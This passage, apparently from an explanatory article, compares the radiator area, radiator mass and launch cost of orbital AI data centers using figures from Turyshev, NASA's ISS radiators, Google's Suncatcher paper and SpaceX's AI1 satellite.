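A = P / (εησT⁴ − q)

P is the heat load in watts, and ε, σ and T are the emissivity, the constant and the temperature in the radiation law. η (eta) is the share of the surface's radiated heat that escapes to open space, and q is the heat that each square metre absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft. Turyshev's base case sets η at 0.85 and q at 150 watts, the same deductions as before. A panel edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth could shed more heat per square metre. It absorbs only about 50 watts per square metre on each face at Suncatcher's altitude, and a good layout could give it an almost unobstructed view of space.

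| Heat load and panel temperature | No absorbed heat | Edge-on panel, clear view | Turyshev's base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW at 60 °C, one face | 1.6 m² | 1.7 m² | 2.6 m² |
| 120 kW at 60 °C, both faces | 96 m² | 104 m² | 157 m² |
| 1 GW at 60 °C, both faces | 0.80 km² | 0.87 km² | 1.30 km² |
| 1 GW at 20 °C, both faces | 1.33 km² | 1.53 km² | 2.95 km² |

Turyshev also adds 25 percent to the computing load for power conversion, pumps, radios and other equipment. The 120-kilowatt satellite would then shed 150 kilowatts of heat and need about 196 square metres of panel. The other figures here exclude this addition because its size depends on the design.

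Google's test satellite is a much easier case. Even if it turned its full kilowatt of solar power into heat all day, it would need no more than about 2.6 square metres of radiator at 60 °C. Two or three sides of a satellite the size of a household refrigerator, at a little over 1 square metre each, would be enough if they faced away from the Sun and carried no other equipment. At 5 kg per square metre, the radiator would weigh 13 kg.

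### Hotter panels or cooler chips

A hotter radiator can shed the same heat from a smaller area. By Turyshev's calculation, raising the panel from 350 K to 385 K (77 °C to 112 °C) would cut the area by almost a third, not counting the heat the panel absorbs. But the chip has to be hotter than the panel, so it would run above 112 °C, which is beyond its limit. Nvidia requires its Rubin chips to stay below 105 °C, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*.

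Heat also makes a chip less efficient well below that limit. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a small current, which wastes electricity. The leakage grows with temperature because more electrons have enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. Chip designers can reduce it with transistors that need a higher voltage to switch on, but these use more energy each time they switch. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* adds that hot chips have less timing margin, the spare time in each clock cycle for a signal to arrive.

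The *Reduced-Mass* study estimates that Rubin uses 0.213 joules to produce one token, a short piece of text, with coolant at 45 °C, and 0.274 joules at 60 °C. At the higher temperature, leakage rises from 8 percent of the total to 24 percent, and the chip has to run more slowly. Combining these estimates with Turyshev's base case gives the amount of hardware a satellite would need to produce the same amount of text, if its radiator were as warm as its coolant.

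| Coolant temperature | Electricity per token | Chips needed | Radiator area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 80% | 86% | 122% |
| 35 °C | 96% | 92% | 117% |
| 45 °C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 °C | 129% | 116% | 99% |
| 85 °C | 151% | 176% | 79% |

Going from 45 °C to 60 °C saves almost no radiator, because the chips produce 29 percent more heat for the same work. The satellite would also need 29 percent more solar panel and 16 percent more chips. At 85 °C the radiator is about a fifth smaller, but the satellite needs three-quarters more chips.

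This is a serious argument against running radiators as hot as possible, as Johnston wants to do at Starcloud, but it depends on weak data. Only the 45 °C row uses Nvidia's published operating conditions. The study extrapolates the other rows and calls for experiments to check them. The 25 °C and 35 °C rows also assume a vapour chamber that keeps the chip within about 7 °C of the radiator, whereas in the liquid-cooled 45 °C case the chip is 40 to 45 °C hotter than the coolant.

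Cooler chips should last longer too. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical and physical changes. For a typical kind of chip wear, warming from 75 °C to 85 °C would nearly halve the expected life. This matters more in orbit, where worn-out chips are hard to replace.

The *Reduced-Mass* design uses the back of the solar panels as a large, cool radiator, which adds no area to the satellite. Its solar cells produce up to 370 watts per square metre, and under nearly ideal assumptions the back of the panel can radiate that much heat at about 22 °C in a 1,000 km orbit. But the cells cannot lose their own waste heat through the back, so they run at about 87 °C, which lowers the efficiency of the best cells from 31 to 27 percent. With cheaper cells, some of that heat would have to pass through the back, warming it to about 35 °C.

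### When a satellite needs pumps

A heat pipe can carry less heat over longer distances, so heat pipes suit a small satellite or a panel with its own chips. Pumped liquid works better for a satellite with 120 kilowatts of chips in one rack.

The coolant warms as it passes the chips, so chips at the end of the line run hotter than those at the start. Faster flow reduces the difference, but Turyshev notes that pump power grows faster than the flow. If the pressure drop grows with the square of the flow, pump power grows with the cube. Halving the coolant's temperature rise from 10 °C to 5 °C would then require twice the flow and about eight times the pump power, or 8 to 16 kilowatts instead of the 1 to 2 estimated earlier for a 120-kilowatt satellite. Wider tubes would reduce the pump power but would hold more coolant and weigh more.

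Large radiators can combine pumped liquid with heat pipes. *Thermal Systems Engineering for Nuclear Electric Propulsion (NEP) High Temperature Radiators* (Grier, Stark and colleagues, 2025) describes a NASA concept for a nuclear-powered ship to Mars. A pump would send liquid metal along a main line, and sealed heat pipes filled with water would spread the heat across the panels. Pumping the liquid through the panels as well would save about 5 percent of the mass, but shielding 3,000 square metres of panel against leaks would cancel the saving. If a meteoroid hits a heat pipe, only that pipe loses its fluid.

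Designers can avoid long loops by spreading out the chips. The vapour chambers in the *Reduced-Mass* design carry heat less than about a metre, and the water loops in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* need only small pumps.

### The International Space Station's radiators

The space station has the best-documented large radiators in orbit. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) describes two main ammonia loops, each able to remove 35 kilowatts of heat, and four separate radiators for the equipment that handles power from the solar arrays. Each of these four radiators measures 3.12 by 13.6 metres, weighs 741 kg and can shed up to 14 kilowatts, which works out to 53 kg per kilowatt.

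| | One solar-array radiator | All station radiators |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum heat shed | 14 kW | about 125 kW |
| Radiating surface, both faces | 85 m² | about 1,300 m² |
| Heat shed per m² of surface | 165 W | 96 W |
| Mass per m² of surface | 8.7 kg | about 7.0 kg |
| Mass per kW | 53 kg | about 73 kg |

The figures for the whole station come from Grier and colleagues. Their 1,300 square metres must count both faces, since the panels cover only about 600. Their figure for mass per square metre is probably lower because they left out some of the machinery that unfolds the panels.

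These radiators shed little heat for their mass, mainly because they are cold. The station must keep its crew comfortable, so its main loops deliver ammonia at about 3 °C, and the panels radiate at an average of about 12 °C. At 60 °C, under Turyshev's base case, the same solar-array radiator could shed about 33 kilowatts instead of 14, and its mass per kilowatt would fall from 53 kg to 23 kg.

The station also provides a check on Turyshev's allowance for absorbed heat. His formula gives about 136 watts per square metre at 12 °C, but the station's radiators are rated at only 96. His base case is therefore not obviously too pessimistic for radiators like the station's, which pass in and out of sunlight and have large structures around them. A dawn-dusk satellite with nothing beside its radiator should shed more heat per square metre than the station does.

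The pumps add more weight. Each main loop has a 354 kg pump module, including tanks, valves and controls, or about 10 kg per kilowatt of heat it can move. At that rate, the pumps for a 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.2 tons. NASA designed the modules so that astronauts or robots could replace them, and a mass-produced satellite could use much lighter ones. Even so, an estimate that counts only the panels leaves out an important part of the cooling system.

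### From area to mass

Turyshev assumes that radiators weigh 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including structure and puncture protection, with 5 as a base value. Grier and colleagues want less than 4.5 for the Mars ship. The tether design's radiators are far lighter. The one for each 2-kilowatt unit measures about 2 by 3 metres and weighs about 5 kg, or 0.8 kg per square metre, the weight of an aluminium sheet 0.3 mm thick. Thin graphite fins make this conceivable, but the design is preliminary, and such panels have to survive launch vibration and hold water for years.

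These figures are hard to compare because a square metre can mean the panel or its radiating surface. A two-sided panel weighing 5 kg per square metre has 2.5 kg per square metre of radiating surface. The station's solar-array radiators weigh 17.5 kg per square metre of panel. The figure used below, 5 kg per square metre of panel, is less than a third of what NASA flew but in the middle of Turyshev's range.

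At 5 kg per square metre, the 96 square metres of panel for a 120-kilowatt satellite weigh 480 kg, and the 157 square metres in Turyshev's base case weigh about 780 kg. Turyshev applies the 5 kg to each square metre of surface rather than of panel, which doubles the base-case weight to about 1,570 kg. The radiator therefore weighs between 4 and 13 kg per kilowatt. Whether engineers count panel area or surface area affects this figure as much as the radiator's temperature does.

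The parts that make repairs possible, at 1 to 3 kg per kilowatt by the estimate given earlier, would add to this.

### Where the figure of 40 percent comes from

Grier and colleagues put the cooling system at 40 to 60 percent of a nuclear electric propulsion system's dry mass, meaning its mass without propellant. The propulsion system includes the reactor, the machinery that makes electricity and the electric engines. One claim about orbital data centers is that NASA studies put radiators above 40 percent of a power system's mass at high power, but such a figure describes nuclear spacecraft.

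The reactor in the NASA concept turns about 34 percent of its heat into electricity, so a Mars ship with 2 megawatts of electric power has to shed about 4 megawatts of waste heat before it uses any of the electricity. Solar cells also waste most of the energy they absorb, but they radiate it from their own surface, so an orbital data center's separate radiator has to remove only the heat from the electricity that its computers and other equipment use. Per kilowatt of electricity, that is roughly a third as much heat as on the Mars ship if the ship's radiators also have to remove the heat from the electricity it uses, or half as much if they don't.

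*Space Solar Power Review Vol 10 Num 1 1991* puts the radiator at 57 percent of total system mass at 1,000 kilowatts of electricity, for a system that includes its own power conversion machinery.

Turyshev's solar-powered example happens to give a similar share. Each kilowatt of computing needs 16.9 kg of solar panels and 12.5 kg of radiator, so the radiator makes up about 43 percent of their combined mass. The computer's packaging, structure, propulsion and other equipment add 5 to 30 kg, which lowers the radiator's share of the satellite to 21 to 37 percent. If the radiator panels emit heat from both faces and weigh 5 kg per square metre of panel, the radiator's mass is halved and its share falls further.

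### Starmind's 70 kilowatts per ton

SpaceX says the first Starmind satellite, AI1, has an efficiency of 70 kilowatts per ton. The satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons if that figure is based on its peak load of 150 kilowatts, or about 1.7 tons if it is based on the average load of 120 kilowatts.

Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck reported a radiator area of up to 110 square metres. That is enough for the average load if it is the area of two-sided panels, counting only one face. The panels would have to run at about 55 °C with a clear view of space and little absorbed heat, or at about 83 °C in Turyshev's base case. At peak load they would have to run at 73 to 99 °C, and the upper end would leave almost no room for the temperature drop between chip and panel. If the 110 square metres counted both faces, the radiator would have to run at about 109 °C even at the average load with no absorbed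 heat. That is too hot for the chips, so SpaceX almost certainly means the area of one face.

The radiator's weight is harder to judge. At 5 kg per square metre, it would weigh 550 kg, about a quarter of a 2.1-ton satellite. Solar panels take up a larger share of the weight. Turyshev cites a survey that found spacecraft panels produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram, and uses 100 as a base value.

| Part of a 2.1-ton AI1 | Base values | Light end of the ranges |
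|---|---|---|
| Radiator, 110 m² | 550 kg | 220 kg |
| Solar panels, 150 kW | 1,500 kg | 910 kg |
| Left for everything else | about 90 kg | about 1,000 kg |

The base values leave almost no mass for the computer. The lightest panels in both ranges leave about a ton for the chips, pumps, coolant, structure, engines and laser links. A full Nvidia rack of this power weighs about 1.4 tons on Earth, though SpaceX could remove much of its metal frame.

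So 70 kilowatts per ton leaves room for the radiator only if SpaceX also makes the rest of the satellite unusually light. Existing Starlink satellites suggest this is within reach. The Starlink V2 Mini's solar panels produce about 49 kilowatts per ton of satellite, based on figures that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues collected. AI1 would need to improve on that by about 40 percent while carrying a computer that makes far more heat. Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt corresponds to only 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton, so it looks pessimistic for a company that already builds Starlinks.

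*Reduced-Mass* claims more than 100 kilowatts per ton for a 150-ton satellite with 16,000 panels of 1 kilowatt each. That is about 9.4 kg of satellite per panel. The solar cells and their backing would take about 1.5 kg, and the radiator's aluminium face and wick about 3.6 kg. That would leave roughly 4 kg for the computer, the rest of the vapour chamber and a share of the structure and engines. This is a very tight mass budget for hardware that has not been built, and the design assumes custom versions of every component.

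### Launch prices now and in the 2030s

Google's paper, by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, uses a present price of $3,600 per kilogram to low orbit on a reusable Falcon 9. Turyshev's comparison uses about $3,400, and Forethought's estimate was only about $1,500. For the future, Google's paper uses $200, which SpaceX and others often name as the price below which launch might stop being the main obstacle to very large projects.

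| Radiator for 120 kW of computing | Mass | Launch at $200/kg | Launch at $3,600/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 m², no absorbed heat, 5 kg/m² | 480 kg | $96,000 ($800 per kW) | $1.7 million ($14,400 per kW) |
| 157 m², Turyshev's base case, 5 kg/m² | 780 kg | $157,000 ($1,300 per kW) | $2.8 million ($23,500 per kW) |
| 157 m², 10 kg/m² | 1,570 kg | $313,000 ($2,600 per kW) | $5.6 million ($47,000 per kW) |

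At $1,500 per kilogram, the lightest of these radiators would cost $720,000 to launch, or $6,000 per kilowatt.

Google used a learning curve to forecast that the launch price could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035. From Falcon 1 to Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. The price reached about $1,800 with Falcon Heavy, after SpaceX had launched about 400 tons. At the same rate, reaching $200 would take nearly ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tons. Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, would need about 1,800 launches to carry that much at 200 tons per flight, or 180 launches a year for ten years.

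The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put between about 18 and 24 percent, depending on the data they used. The curve would reach $200 after about 100,000 tons (500 Starship flights) at 24 percent, or about 860,000 tons (4,300 flights) at 18 percent. Extending the curve also assumes that Starship, a new kind of rocket, will follow the trend of older ones.

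The paper therefore makes a separate estimate from Starship's planned design. If SpaceX flies each part ten times, its own cost might fall to $60 per kilogram or less, and customers would pay less than $250 even with a 75 percent profit margin. With no reuse, the cost would be about $460. The minimum is the cost of fuel, about $8 per kilogram. These estimates depend on rockets meeting their targets, but they show that reaching $200 does not require new physics or a different fuel.

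Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years, adding, "I think it will take longer than that." This fits his team's own forecast, since five years from the launch would be 2031.

### Cooling and the total cost

Launching a radiator at $200 per kilogram would probably cost less than building a cooling plant on Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts cooling systems at $5 billion to $10 billion of the $35 billion to $60 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt data center. That is $5,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt, while launching a radiator at $200 per kilogram would cost $800 to $2,600 per kilowatt. At $3,600 per kilogram, the launch alone would cost more than the cooling plant.

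The same figures raise the break-even radiator mass estimated earlier for AI1, which assumed a cooling plant costing $2,000 per kilowatt. At Forethought's launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, that mass was about 2 kg per square metre of radiator. With a plant costing $5,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt, it would be about 4 to 8 kg, which covers most of Turyshev's range but leaves no money for building the radiator.

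Once launch is cheap, the radiator could easily cost more to build than to launch. If we assume that finished panels, tubes and joints cost $1,000 per kilogram to make, the lightest radiator in the table would cost, per kilowatt, $4,000 to build and $800 to launch. None of the studies gives a manufacturing price for this kind of radiator, which is the largest gap in the comparison.

| Cost per kW of computing | At $200/kg | At $3,600/kg |
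|---|---|---|
| Launching the radiator (4–13 kg) | $800–2,600 | $14,400–47,000 |
| Launching a whole satellite like AI1 (14 kg) | $2,900 | $51,000 |
| Launching a whole satellite in Turyshev's range (40 kg) | $8,000 | $144,000 |
| Cooling plant on Earth | $5,000–10,000 | $5,000–10,000 |
| Computing hardware | $12,000–20,000 | $12,000–20,000 |

At today's launch prices, launching the satellite is the largest cost, and the radiator adds much of that cost because it is a large part of the weight. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, the computing hardware would cost several times as much as launching the radiator.

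The studies reach different conclusions mostly because they assume different weights per kilowatt. Turyshev compares the cost of building and launching everything except the chips with the $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt that power equipment, cooling and buildings cost on Earth. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a satellite breaks even only if building and launching it costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At AI1's 14 kg per kilowatt, the same calculation gives a limit of $700 to $2,800. Even the higher figure is below the Falcon 9 price, which covers only the launch.

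The *Cost and Network Limits* study assumes only 10 kg per kilowatt, a figure from Elon Musk, which puts the cost of launching a gigawatt at $2 billion if launch costs $200 per kilogram. It also describes cooling 100 kilowatts without pumps as plausible, which is too optimistic because it sizes the radiator at 370 K, Musk's figure for the chips' operating temperature, and ignores absorbed heat. If the panels were 30 °C cooler than the chips and Turyshev's deductions applied, 100 kilowatts would need about 116 square metres of two-sided panel instead of 47. Heat pipes would also have trouble carrying that much heat so far from a single rack.

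Johnston's estimate falls between these two. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, he said that orbit would become competitive at about $500 per kilogram, with infrastructure at less than $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million in the United States. Starcloud-3 would weigh about 15 kg per kilowatt, so launching it at that price would cost $7.5 million per megawatt. If the $5 million excludes launch, the total would be about $12.5 million per megawatt, which is consistent with the low end of his range for Earth. He also said that Starcloud has already made radiators at a fraction of the mass and cost of the space station's, but the company has not yet flown one on this scale.

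*Deep Tech to Space* (2026) concludes that data centers in space are technically feasible now but, according to recent studies, not yet competitive on cost.

Even if launch were cheap, other costs that have little to do with heat would remain. Turyshev estimates that if 10 percent of satellites fail each year, a five-year fleet delivers less computing, and each unit costs about 27 percent more. For chips at $12,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt, that adds roughly $3,200 to $5,400 per kilowatt, more than the cost of launching even the heaviest radiator in the table at $200 per kilogram. A dedicated network of ground stations could add $10,000 per kilowatt in one of his examples. The *Cost and Network Limits* study identifies the main weakness as the links between satellites, which are much slower than the cables in a data center. It concludes that satellites might answer users' questions at a reasonable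 cost but are unlikely to compete with data centers on Earth for training the largest models.
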